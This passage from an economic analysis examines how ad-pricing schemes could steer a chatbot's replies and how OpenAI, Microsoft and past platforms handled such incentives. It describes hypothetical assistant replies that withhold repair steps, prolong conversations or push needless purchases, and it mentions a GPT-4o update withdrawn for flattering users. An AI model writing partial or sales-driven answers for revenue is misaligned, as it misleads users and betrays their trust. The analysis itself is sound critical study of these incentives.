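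Even if the argument is right, the host has a reason to steer users towards a purchase. A host that bills only for impressions would gain as much as one that takes a fee on each sale if it told everyone to replace the chain. Switching from CPA to CPM would protect users from that incentive only if the impression price did not reflect the sales.

### When one price covers many kinds of reply

Advertisers on ChatGPT can't easily work out what each impression is worth. Southern (2026) reported in late November, in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, that OpenAI's system writes the queries used to match ads and that advertisers can't see them. Advertisers have been asking for more information about how users' intent leads to placements, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*.

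An advertiser on plain CPM or CPC sets a maximum bid for a whole group of ads. The advertiser's context hints help the system find suitable conversations but, according to OpenAI, don't guarantee delivery in particular ones. So a single bid may cover both a user with a broken chain and one daydreaming about a tour.

Suppose 10,000 users all get the complete answer, and advertisers pay a CPM of $12, which is what those impressions are worth to them. The host then gives 1,000 of the users the topic turn instead:

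| Situation | Impressions | CPM | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the complete answer | 10,000 | $12.00 | $120.00 |
| 1,000 users get the topic turn, old price | 13,000 | $12.00 | $156.00 |
| 1,000 users get the topic turn, new price | 13,000 | $9.42 | $122.40 |

The host earns 30% more at first. Once advertisers notice that the average impression brings fewer sales and lower their bids to match, the gain shrinks to 2%, which is how much more the ads are actually worth. Computing the extra 3,000 replies costs about $10, so the host ends up worse off.

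The host might not discover this from an ordinary experiment. If it gives the topic turn to 1% of users and the complete answer to everyone else, both groups' impressions sell at the same pooled price. Even after bids fully adjust, users who get the topic turn earn the host 4.67 cents each and the others 1.17 cents, so the topic turn looks four times as profitable. If the host then gave it to everyone, revenue would settle at 1.44 cents per user, and after computing costs the host would keep 0.11 cents per user instead of 0.87.

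The same experiment would miss the gain from reply D. Each user who got reply D would see one ad at the pooled price, like a user who got the complete answer, although advertisers would eventually pay twelve times as much if everyone got reply D. With a pooled price, small experiments exaggerate the reward for long conversations and hide the reward for recommending products. A host could avoid both mistakes by changing the replies in a whole country and waiting to see what advertisers there bid.

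A small host that sells its ads through a network has less reason to correct the error. If advertisers set one bid for the whole network, the other members bear most of the loss when the average price falls, while the small host keeps nearly all the revenue from its extra impressions.

### What the ad system can predict

When an advertiser sets a conversion goal, the host's software estimates how much each click is worth to that advertiser. It can use the conversation to do this, so it could in principle bid $4.80 for a click under one reply and $0.60 for a click under another. The billed event would then matter much less than it does under plain CPM or CPC.

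The result depends on how finely the system can distinguish replies. Suppose it can't tell them apart and predicts that 2% of people who click will buy, whatever they have read. It then bids $1.20 for every click. Under oCPC, reply E, the unfinished diagnosis, earns 6 cents per user and reply D earns 3.6, so E wins as it did under plain click pricing. If the system also predicts the same click rate for every impression, it bids the same amount for each, and the topic turn wins under oCPM as it did under plain impression pricing.

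A host that charged for actual sales would still earn the most from reply D if the same ads appeared, however bad its predictions were. So the billed event matters most when predictions are poor.

Good predictions need many examples, and purchases are rare. Similarweb measured an overall click rate of 0.68% on ChatGPT ads, according to PPC Land. Kaiser and Schulze found that 0.37% of visits led to a purchase. Together, those figures suggest about one purchase per 40,000 impressions, although they come from different samples. To collect 100 purchases, a shop would need about four million impressions, costing $100,000 at a CPM of $25.

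The ad system can learn faster than any one shop because it has results from many advertisers. It can also learn from sign-ups, which may be more common than purchases. Still, OpenAI advises advertisers to choose an event that happens often enough to judge performance, and warns that poor tracking makes optimisation less effective.

The host also has a conflict of interest, because it makes the predictions and collects the money. If it overestimated every conversion rate by a fifth, every bid in the auction would rise by a fifth, and so would the price of each click. Nothing in OpenAI's documentation suggests that it does this. An advertiser could check for overestimates by dividing its spending by its conversions, but a shop with three sales a month would have too little data to learn much.

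Reported conversions may not be a fully independent check either. PPC Land found that OpenAI's documentation allows for modelled conversions, where OpenAI estimates whether to credit an ad with a purchase that OpenAI couldn't otherwise match to an ad. An advertiser might then be comparing one of OpenAI's estimates with another.

### Who pays when the sales don't come

An advertiser who sets a conversion goal still pays for clicks or impressions that bring no sales. OpenAI says that fewer conversions than expected do not by themselves entitle an advertiser to a refund.

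The risk is large for a small shop. If it buys 100 clicks at $1.20 each and 2% of visitors usually buy, it expects two sales for its $120, but it has a 13% chance of making none and a 14% chance of making at least four. A cautious shop might offer only $1 per click. If it could pay $60 per sale instead, it would have no reason to lower its offer, and the host would earn an average of $1.20 per click.

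A host with 100,000 advertisers can carry this risk more easily than a single shop, because good and bad luck average out across them. It could therefore earn more by charging per sale, much as an insurer earns a premium. But as the previous section described, charging per sale would attract shops that sell to few of their visitors, and the host would depend on shops to report their sales honestly.

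Risk probably has little effect on which reply earns the most. For $120, the shop gets 100 clicks under reply E or 25 under reply D. Either way it expects two sales, and the chance of making none is 13% for reply E and 12% for reply D, so a cautious shop would lower both bids by about the same proportion.

The billed event can also change what advertisers do. Dellarocas showed that paying per sale gives a shop a reason to raise its prices, so conversion pricing and impression pricing can bring in different amounts of revenue even when everyone predicts perfectly and nobody minds risk.

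### How long prices take to adjust

Bids on ChatGPT probably adjust slowly. Osmundson wrote in September that, after six months of ads, advertisers still had little idea what a good result looked like. OpenAI doesn't recommend a particular Bid Cap and advises advertisers to wait for enough results before changing their bids much.

Reporting causes some of the delay. Conversions can take 24 to 48 hours to appear, and PPC Land describes a screenshot of OpenAI's ad tool that shows a 30-day window for counting purchases after a click. An advertiser using that window may not know for a month how many sales today's clicks produced.

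Random variation in sales causes a longer delay. Suppose a shop gets 200 clicks a month and usually sells to 2% of those visitors, or four people. The assistant then starts giving answers that attract idle clicks, and the rate falls to 1%. The shop now expects two sales a month, but even at the old rate it would have made two or fewer in about one month in four, so a sensible owner wouldn't cut the bid after one bad month.

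Each month that the old price lasts, the host in the earlier example earns $33.60 more per 10,000 users than it will once bids catch up. Conversion goals should shorten the delay, because the ad system can lower its predictions without waiting for each shop to change its bid. So a host that moves advertisers from plain click bidding to oCPC gives up some of the temporary profit from misleading clicks.

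### Pricing ads inside the answer

ChatGPT's standard ads appear below the reply, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each one, according to EconoTimes. A host could instead put ads in the middle of an answer or recommend a sponsor's product in the answer's own sentences. A user who reads such a recommendation may have little need to click, so clicks would be a poor measure of what the advertiser gets.

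Suppose 10,000 people read an answer that recommends a brand of chain. Two of them click the link, and ten others buy the chain later because of what they read. If a sale is worth $60 to the brand, those ten sales are worth $600. The brand could pay 6 cents per impression or $300 per click. If it paid per click, one accidental click would cost it $300, and the host would earn nothing on a day without clicks. Charging for impressions is more practical when clicks are this rare.

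#### Bids on broad subjects

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which advertisers bid for impressions. The assistant first writes a complete answer without ads. The ad system then inserts labelled ads between passages, leaving the assistant's sentences unchanged. Because the advertisers write the ads in advance, the host can check them for false claims.

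Advertisers don't see the conversation. They bid on broad genres such as hotels, airlines or food, and the host estimates how likely it is that the reader at a given point is interested in each genre. The ad's estimated value at that point is

sum over genres of (bid for the genre × chance that the reader is interested in it)

For example, a bicycle shop might bid 4 cents for bicycle parts and 1 cent for travel. After a paragraph about worn chains, the host might estimate an 80% chance that the user is interested in parts and a 10% chance that they are interested in travel, so the ad slot is worth 3.3 cents to the shop. After a paragraph about a tour, with the percentages reversed, the slot is worth 1.2 cents.

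The host chooses the set of ads with the highest total value. Each winner pays an amount equal to the value that the other advertisers lose because it takes part, a rule known as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. This rule extends the second-price auction to several places, and honest bidding remains the best strategy when the estimates are right. In a simulation, a laptop took about 1.25 seconds to run the auction with 100,000 advertisers and 100 places.

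When advertisers can bid only on broad genres, a single price again covers different kinds of impression. Xu and colleagues give the example of a low-cost airline that values readers looking for economy tickets much more than readers looking for business class, but can bid only on "Airlines". Suppose an economy reader is worth 5 cents to the airline, a business-class reader is worth 1 cent, and the two are equally common. The airline bids 3 cents for both. If the assistant then starts writing more about business travel, the airline overpays until it notices and lowers its bid.

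Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how much an advertiser can gain by bidding dishonestly:

largest gain = 2 × (valuation error + coherence error) × highest possible value

The valuation error is the largest gap between an advertiser's bid for a genre and what a particular place is worth to it, as a share of the highest possible value. The coherence error measures how wrong the host is about readers' interests. For the airline, the valuation error is 2 cents out of 5, or 0.4. Even if the host judges interests perfectly, the limit is 4 cents on an impression worth at most 5 cents, so the guarantee is useful only when genres are much narrower than "Airlines".

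Judging interests is also difficult. Xu and colleagues asked 36 people to rate how well ads from ten genres would fit at 31 points in seven answers. The best language models' ratings correlated with the average human rating at about 0.66, compared with about 0.3 for simpler methods based on embeddings. Turning such ratings into probabilities would require data from real users.

#### Bids that shape the text

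Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, keep per-click pricing. They have no public click records for ads inside answers, so they use simulated readers instead. A language model scores each ad on relevance, writing quality and four other features. A formula then adjusts the result for 30 invented personalities, and a smaller model learns to predict the average score.

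Five annotators compared 100 pairs of ads, and in 92% of pairs the majority picked the ad that the smaller model had scored higher. But the score doesn't measure click rate, and Turner-Smith and colleagues say that only data from real users can connect the two. The score also doesn't account for how close the reader is to buying, so it can't distinguish clicks made out of curiosity from clicks that lead to a sale.

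In their pricing scheme, an advertiser's bid pays for attempts at writing the answer. For a bid of 2, the host generates two answers that include the ad and shows the user the one with the higher score. For a bid of 30, it picks the best of 30. The price per click is

bid − (sum of the scores at every bid up to this one ÷ score at this bid)

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score is 0.621 for one answer and 0.647 for the better of two. An advertiser that bids 2 pays 2 − (0.621 + 0.647) ÷ 0.647, or about 0.04 per click. One that bids 30 gets a score of 0.689 and pays 0.58, far less than its bid, because the 29 additional attempts raised the score by only 11%. Under this formula, an advertiser can't gain by misstating what a click is worth to it.

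Here the advertiser's money affects what the user reads, because the host shows the answer it considers most likely to get a click. In Xu and colleagues' system, the assistant finishes its answer before the auction begins. The host still earns more from some answers than others, but advertisers can't pay to change the text.

### The five arrangements side by side

In the table, plain CPM and CPC charge the same price for all five replies, while under oCPC and oCPM the ad system accurately predicts conversions for each reply. The table excludes computing costs.

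| Arrangement | Billed event | Delivery goal | Reply that earns the most | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Impression | Reach | C: topic turn | The advertiser |
| CPC | Click | Clicks | E: unfinished diagnosis | The host if nobody clicks, the advertiser if clicks bring no sales |
| CPA | Conversion | Conversions | D: advice to replace the parts | The host |
| oCPC | Click | Conversions after a click | D, or E if the system can't tell which clicks lead to sales | The host if nobody clicks, the advertiser if clicks bring no sales |
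| oCPM | Impression | Conversions after a click or a view | D, or C if view-through conversions are common | The advertiser |

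## Whether ad revenue reaches the assistant when ads and answers are kept apart

Under conversion pricing, a host earns twelve times as much from advice to replace bicycle parts as from a complete answer. It may still leave the assistant alone. Ad revenue changes what the assistant writes only if four conditions hold:

1. The behaviour raises the host's revenue.
2. The host measures revenue, or something that tends to rise with it.
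3. That measure helps decide how the host trains, instructs or releases the assistant.
4. Nothing else, such as the risk of losing subscribers, cancels the effect.

The payment schemes determine whether a behaviour raises revenue, and any company that sells ads measures its revenue. OpenAI also tracks usage. According to Noble Studios, a marketing agency, OpenAI says that ads haven't measurably changed how people use ChatGPT and that the share of people who dismiss an ad has halved since launch. The dispute is mostly about whether such measures influence the assistant and whether anything limits that influence.

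### How revenue could influence the assistant

A host could score each reply by the ad money it brought in and train the assistant to raise that score. OpenAI says it doesn't do this and optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. But ad revenue can also influence the assistant through decisions made without any mention of ads.

Developers train assistants partly on signals from users, such as ratings and return visits. Suppose users press the thumbs-up button after 1% of replies, whatever the reply contains. The complete answer to the bicycle question then gets one thumbs-up per 100 conversations, and the partial answer gets three, because its conversations have three replies. A host that counted thumbs-ups per conversation rather than per reply would train the assistant to split its answers. Ratings can also mislead in other ways. OpenAI had used them to train the GPT-4o update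 that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

Launch experiments can have a similar effect without any training. Before releasing a change to everyone, a host usually tries it on a small random group. Suppose it tests 20 small changes a year, each equally likely to raise or lower messages per user by 1%. If it keeps only those that raise the number, it keeps about ten, and messages per user grow by about 10% in a year, even though nobody designed the changes to prolong conversations.

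Some assistants also suggest follow-up questions for the user to tap. A team that judges these suggestions by how often users tap them will come to prefer tempting ones, and each tap produces another reply with room for an ad.

The quickest way to change an assistant is to edit its system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. Adding a sentence that asks for short answers and an offer of more detail could make many complete answers partial. The host might have a good reason to add it, since short answers are easier to read on a phone.

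Finally, the host chooses which model free users get. If a cheaper model needs three replies to solve a problem that a better one solves in two, it brings in 7.5 cents at the example's CPM instead of 5. But the better model's advice might lead to more purchases, so the weaker model doesn't always earn more ad revenue.

### Why measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones

A company that wants good answers could still neglect them, because it can count return visits and ad revenue far more easily than it can tell whether an answer left something out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can't measure them all equally well. If more work on one task makes the others harder to do, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers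 paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

Suppose a product team divides its effort between return visits, which the host measures, and complete answers, which it can't measure. The team cares about complete answers anyway, as much as if it earned a reward of 1 for each unit of effort. Its cost of effort is

cost = ½ × (effort on visits)² + ½ × (effort on answers)² + ½ × effort on visits × effort on answers

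The last term makes the two tasks compete for the team's attention. The team chooses the efforts that give it the largest reward after this cost:

| Reward for return visits | Effort on return visits | Effort on complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The team cares about complete answers just as much in the last row as in the first, yet it has stopped working on them.

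A sensible employer would expect this and weaken the reward. If the measure is accurate, the best reward in this example is

value of return visits − ½ × value of complete answers

where each value is what a unit of that effort is worth to the host. If complete answers are worth at least twice as much as return visits, the host should offer no reward for return visits at all. Holmström and Milgrom's result therefore gives a company that values its answers a reason to promise not to optimise for an easily counted target such as time spent.

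Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one worker handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles those that are hard to measure. The first worker can then have strong incentives without harming the second's work. For a host, that would mean judging the ad team by revenue and keeping revenue figures away from the people who shape the answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* calls for a similar separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that work on the assistant's alignment, as well as independent audits.

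### What OpenAI's separation blocks

OpenAI keeps ads and answers apart, at least in its software. EconoTimes reported that the ad services, models and code are separate from those that generate replies, and that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay an answer. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes the language model that suggests ads for the auction as a custom "orchestrator" that interprets what the user wants over several turns.

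Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's Asad Awan said ads are visually and technically separate from the answers. Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts, reports from an OpenAI discussion that the model writing the answer isn't given any information about which ad is on the screen unless the user presses a button to ask about it. If so, an ad due to appear below a reply can't lead ChatGPT to praise the bicycle shop that placed it, and the shop can't pay for a mention.

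Keeping ads and answers apart protects a reply while ChatGPT is writing it. But training, launch experiments and changes to the system prompt happen earlier, and the people responsible for them could look at revenue figures even if the ad and answer systems share no code. The assistant may therefore have acquired a general habit of recommending products, even if it has no information about current advertisers.

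OpenAI's principles of January 2026 go further than its software. OpenAI says there that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it does not optimise for time spent, and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. The table compares the separate software with the pledge on time spent:

| Route | Does separate ad software block it? | Does the pledge on time spent cover it? |
|---|---|---|
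| Promoting the advertiser shown below the reply | Yes, if the assistant can't see the ad | No |
| Training on ratings or return visits | No | No |
| Keeping changes that do well in launch experiments | No | Only if the experiment counts time spent |
| Suggesting follow-up questions | No | Only if the aim is a longer session |
| Instructing the assistant to give partial answers | No | Only if the aim is a longer session |
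| Choosing the model for free users | No | No |

The promise that ads do not influence answers could close most of these gaps, but it could mean either that no particular ad affects the reply above it or, more broadly, that the ad business has no effect on how OpenAI builds the assistant. Keeping ads and answers in separate software supports only the narrower meaning.

A host that promises to put trust ahead of revenue can still use revenue to break ties. If two versions of the assistant score equally well with users and one earns more, a manager could choose the more profitable version without breaking the promise. How often that happens depends on how well the host measures quality. If its tests can't detect when a diagnosis leaves out repair steps, a version that gives worse answers will get the same score as a better one.

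OpenAI acknowledges that how it charges for ads affects what it works on. According to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI's New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*, Awan said that click pricing gives the company an incentive to make its ads more relevant and better targeted. He was talking about the ad system, where that incentive mostly helps users. Click pricing would also affect work on the assistant if its developers were held responsible for clicks.

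### Hitzig's criticism and OpenAI's case

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026, as the ad test began, and explained why in an essay in *The New York Times*. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first version of ChatGPT's ads to follow the company's principles but feared that later versions would not, because a growing ad business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. She cited Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and argued that those commitments eroded.

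Hitzig also argued that ads based on what people have confided to ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. Her proposed alternatives included charging business customers more to fund free access, and independent oversight with binding authority over how the company uses personal data.

Reece (2026) had made a shorter version of the argument when OpenAI announced its principles in January, writing that a company that earns money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had applied similar reasoning to a competitor. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* cites his November 2025 remark that ads on a Google search depend on "Google doing badly".

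OpenAI argues that its business depends on trust. In January it said that it would keep putting users first as the ads developed, and that it would always offer a way to avoid them. Its ad executives tell advertisers that user experience comes before advertisers' returns, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*. In AdExchanger's *At Its First Ever Cannes*, the company's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, says she wants people to judge the ads by whether they help users get things done, not by impressions or time spent. Before it introduced ads, OpenAI had already said it was prioritising satisfaction and completed tasks over time spent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

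Hitzig's prediction is about later versions, so good conduct in the first months is weak evidence against it. OpenAI already relaxed one set of rules in April by allowing ads in some conversations about health, law and money. That fits her prediction, but the change affected where ads appear, not what ChatGPT says. OpenAI still describes trust as its "North Star" in *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*.

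### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a free account can see whether ads are labeled and whether they appear below the reply. Researchers can also study many users at once. For example, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans.

Testing the answers is harder. An outsider could put the same questions to free accounts with ads on and ads off, and compare how often the replies end in a question or recommend a product. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in replies that end with a question, the test would need about 10,000 replies from each group, which is affordable. But if OpenAI had changed the assistant for everyone, both groups would get the same replies and the test would find no difference. Comparing this year's replies with last year's would pick up the change,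 but also every other difference between the two models.

OpenAI's October post on its ad business, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, has a section headed "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles". The outside checks announced in the post concern brand suitability, which is whether ads appear beside conversations that advertisers would accept. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI is developing pilots with the measurement companies DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). The IAS evaluation will test OpenAI's safeguards in a range of scenarios while keeping real conversations private.

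These checks could reveal an ad beside a conversation about grief, but they aren't designed to reveal whether ad revenue influenced the assistant's advice in a conversation about bicycles. Little is public so far, even about placement. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, reports that only selected advertisers receive the results and that IAS hasn't said how it gets its data.

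Other measurement firms test whether the ads produce sales. Digiday describes this as a check on a platform that would otherwise evaluate its own ads, but adds that nobody has settled how to measure influence inside a conversation.

To verify the broad promise, an auditor would need to look beyond the code at which user signals go into training, which figures managers review before a release, and whether the teams that shape the assistant have revenue targets.

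### What Microsoft trains its ad system to do

Microsoft, which sells ads in Copilot, has published more detail about training ad software for assistants. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs after each reply. A gate first decides whether the conversation is suitable for ads. If it is, a language model called the Orchestrator reads the conversation, writes at most three search queries, and chooses three ads from the results.

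In one example, a user wants a warm beach holiday at Christmas with a direct flight from Heathrow, sees some suggestions and then asks for "anything not in the Caribbean". The Orchestrator has to keep applying the earlier requirements. It searches for beaches in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa, and rejects an ad for a property in Britain.

The researchers reward the Orchestrator on two measures of usefulness to the user: how well each ad helps with the current task, and how different the three ads are from one another. The current version doesn't reward revenue, though the design has room for the interests of advertisers and of the company that shows the ads.

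They train the gate with a separate reward, based on human judgements of whether an ad belongs in the conversation:

| Human judgement | Gate shows ads | Gate shows no ads |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are suitable | +1 | −1 |
| Ads are unsuitable | −2 | +1 |

If p is the chance that ads are suitable, the gate scores an average of 3p − 2 points for showing them and 1 − 2p points for holding them back. Showing them scores higher only when p is above 60%. If each mistake lost 1 point, the threshold would be 50%.

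The human judgements can be strict. When a user asked for a family camping resort near Newton, Massachusetts, the annotator decided against ads because the user was looking for information. A language model prompted to explain this decision generated an explanation that the annotator was wrong and ads for resorts would be helpful, which the researchers discarded. The gate's strictness comes from Microsoft's guidelines, which Microsoft could loosen.

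In offline tests, the new system improved ad relevance by 80% and ad diversity by 60% over the existing system. In an experiment with real users, ad coverage rose by 74% and revenue per mille (per thousand) by 22%. The effect on revenue depends on what the thousand counts. If it counts all replies, with or without ads, and coverage is the share of replies that carry ads, then each reply with ads earned about 30% less than before. If it counts ad impressions, total revenue roughly doubled.

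Either way, Microsoft earned more by training the ad system and leaving the assistant as it was. A host with a poor ad system can improve that system instead of changing the assistant's answers, with less risk to users.

Even when the assistant and the ad system are trained separately, what the assistant writes still affects whether ads appear. The gate allows ads when the user is planning a purchase or when the reply presents concrete options, so a reply that lists three bicycle chains is more likely to carry ads than one that explains how to turn the cable adjuster. The host earns more from the list, but the assistant gets no reward for writing it.

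### When the advertiser's agent does the talking

OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, which let the advertiser talk to the user after a click. It described something similar in January, when it said users might soon be able to ask an ad the questions they needed answered before buying.

ChatGPT can then keep its promise of independent answers, and the user still gets a sales pitch a moment later. Someone with a slipping chain might read ChatGPT's complete answer, click the parts shop's ad and ask the shop's agent whether the chain is worn. The shop profits if its agent says yes. In April, The Next Web (2026) wrote that a conversational ad format then in development mimicked the interface people had come to ChatGPT to use. A user who trusts ChatGPT's answers might also trust the agent, even if it is clearly labeled.

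Sponsored Agents could also change which of the assistant's replies earns the most. The bicycle example assumed that 8% of people who click after advice to replace the parts go on to buy, compared with 2% after the complete answer or the unfinished diagnosis. The difference came from what the assistant had told them. Suppose a skilled sales agent sells to 8% of the people who click, whatever they read first. With a conversion bid of $60 and accurate predictions, revenue per user becomes:

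| Reply | Without a sales agent | With a sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete answer | 1.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| B: partial answer and a question | 1.8 cents | 7.2 cents |
| C: answer, then a cycling tour | 1.44 cents | 11.5 cents |
| D: advice to replace the parts | 14.4 cents | 14.4 cents |
| E: diagnosis without the repair | 6 cents | 24 cents |

The unfinished diagnosis now earns the most, as it did under plain click pricing, because the advertiser's agent does the persuading and this reply sends it the most people. This assumes the agent is equally persuasive with everyone, which is unlikely. People who clicked because they wanted free repair instructions may be harder to sell to than people who already intend to buy a chain.

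### Whether subscriptions hold advertising back

A host that also sells subscriptions can lose subscription revenue if ads make its assistant worse. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single company that offers several plans and sets the quality, amount of advertising and price for each. Users differ in how much they value quality, and each picks the plan that suits them best or leaves.

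In the model, ads reduce the quality users experience. A sponsored recommendation may suit them less well. Users may also trust the answers less, even if the ads don't influence those answers, or hold back details the assistant needs. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived. The company weighs this loss of quality against the ad revenue.

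The company can't see how much each user values quality, so it has to stop people who would pay for an expensive plan from choosing a cheap one. Whenever it improves a cheap plan, it may have to lower the price of the better ones. Economists account for this by using a "virtual value" in place of the user's own valuation:

virtual value = valuation − (share of users with a higher valuation ÷ density of users at this valuation)

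If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to twice the valuation minus 1. Suppose an ad load earns the company 1 unit of money per user and takes away 2 units of quality. These figures are invented, and the quality of the underlying service stays fixed:

| User's valuation | Virtual value | Subscription revenue lost through ads | Net gain from showing ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
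| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The company shows ads to every user except the one with the highest valuation, for whom ads would cost more in subscription revenue than they earn. For the user with a valuation of 0.4, the loss in subscription revenue is negative. The company gains by making this person's plan worse, because subscribers then have less reason to switch to it. The prospect of selling subscriptions therefore reduces ads for the people most willing to pay and can increase them for free users.

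Advertising can still leave some free users better off. Without it, the company in this example would offer nothing useful to anyone with a valuation below 0.5, but ad revenue can make it worthwhile to serve some of them. Ji and colleagues find that advertising leaves users of partly ad-supported plans and ad-free plans worse off, even though the ad-free service stays the same.

Showing more ads on a cheaper plan can let a company charge more for its ad-free plan. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and the plan with ads at $18, and the plan with ads costs $8, as ChatGPT Go does in the United States. The plan with ads leaves this person $10 better off, so the company can charge at most $20 for the ad-free one. If more ads reduce the value of the cheaper plan to $15, the company can charge up to $23 for the same ad-free service.

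In the model, a moderate cap on advertising can help users because it improves the cheaper plans and forces the company to offer subscribers a better deal. A very strict cap or a complete ban may not help, because it removes the revenue that pays for quality. If computing gets cheaper, the company can end up showing fewer ads to people on partly ad-supported plans, but its total ad revenue may still rise because a better service makes the remaining ads more valuable.

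The model leaves out competitors that dissatisfied users could switch to. It also assumes that people consider the loss of quality when they choose a plan, but they may not notice it. For example, someone who buys a new chain and never learns that the old one was fine has no reason to cancel a subscription.

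## What tuning for engagement did to earlier platforms and to chatbots

Ad revenue can change an assistant only if its developers guide their work by a measure that tends to rise with revenue. Social media companies have used such measures to guide their products for years. Some switched to a new measure on a known date, which makes the effects easier to see.

Most of these companies changed their targets without changing their ad pricing. Their history is good evidence of how a target affects a product, but much weaker evidence that the way advertisers paid led companies to adopt that target.

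### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube tuned its recommendations to increase views, using machine learning to find the videos people were most likely to click. Views shot up, but people often hopped from video to video without finishing any. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineering director Cristos Goodrow gives the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight who clicks a picture of a punch and gets a man in his living room talking about the fight. A frustrated viewer who tried several such videos added several views, which the system counted as a success.

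On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the target for its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in one day, while the number of visitors stayed the same and total watch time rose. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though some of that rise may have come before the switch. YouTube made the same change to its search results later that year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

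Creators noticed the change quickly. One, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. Others tried to work out what the new system rewarded. YouTube reported that some had shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. It advised against both, because it was optimising for the length of the whole visit, including whatever people watched next.

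The old target resembles click pricing, since it favoured videos that promised more than they delivered. The new one resembles impression pricing. The switch probably helped the person looking for the fight, and it let YouTube show more ads to people who stayed longer. Because the two interests aligned, we can't tell from this episode which one drove the decision.

Watch time also had a flaw. PPC Land reported that Beaupré, a YouTube director, described a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes, and said the company doesn't want to assume that all time is valuable. Someone reading an answer that keeps putting off the repair steps is in much the same position. YouTube now states long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal of its recommendations and uses surveys to distinguish satisfaction from time spent.

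### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was bad for people. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the effects of the change.

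The documents show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. To reverse the decline, the company scored "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

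Four significant comments counted for more than 100 likes, and an angry comment counted as much as a kind one. These comparisons leave out further multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. But when the company's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

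Publishers and politicians had adapted to the change. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. His example was a post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, they would have been worth 480,000 likes. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, but Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

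Facebook's staff found a partial remedy. The system boosted posts that it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but didn't want to launch the change if it significantly lowered MSI, according to her memo. Facebook's spokesman replied to the report that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which predate social media.

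Facebook replaced time spent with a measure that sounded healthier. Time spent went down, but the feed still got angrier. A pledge like OpenAI's not to optimise for time spent wouldn't rule out a similar change.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

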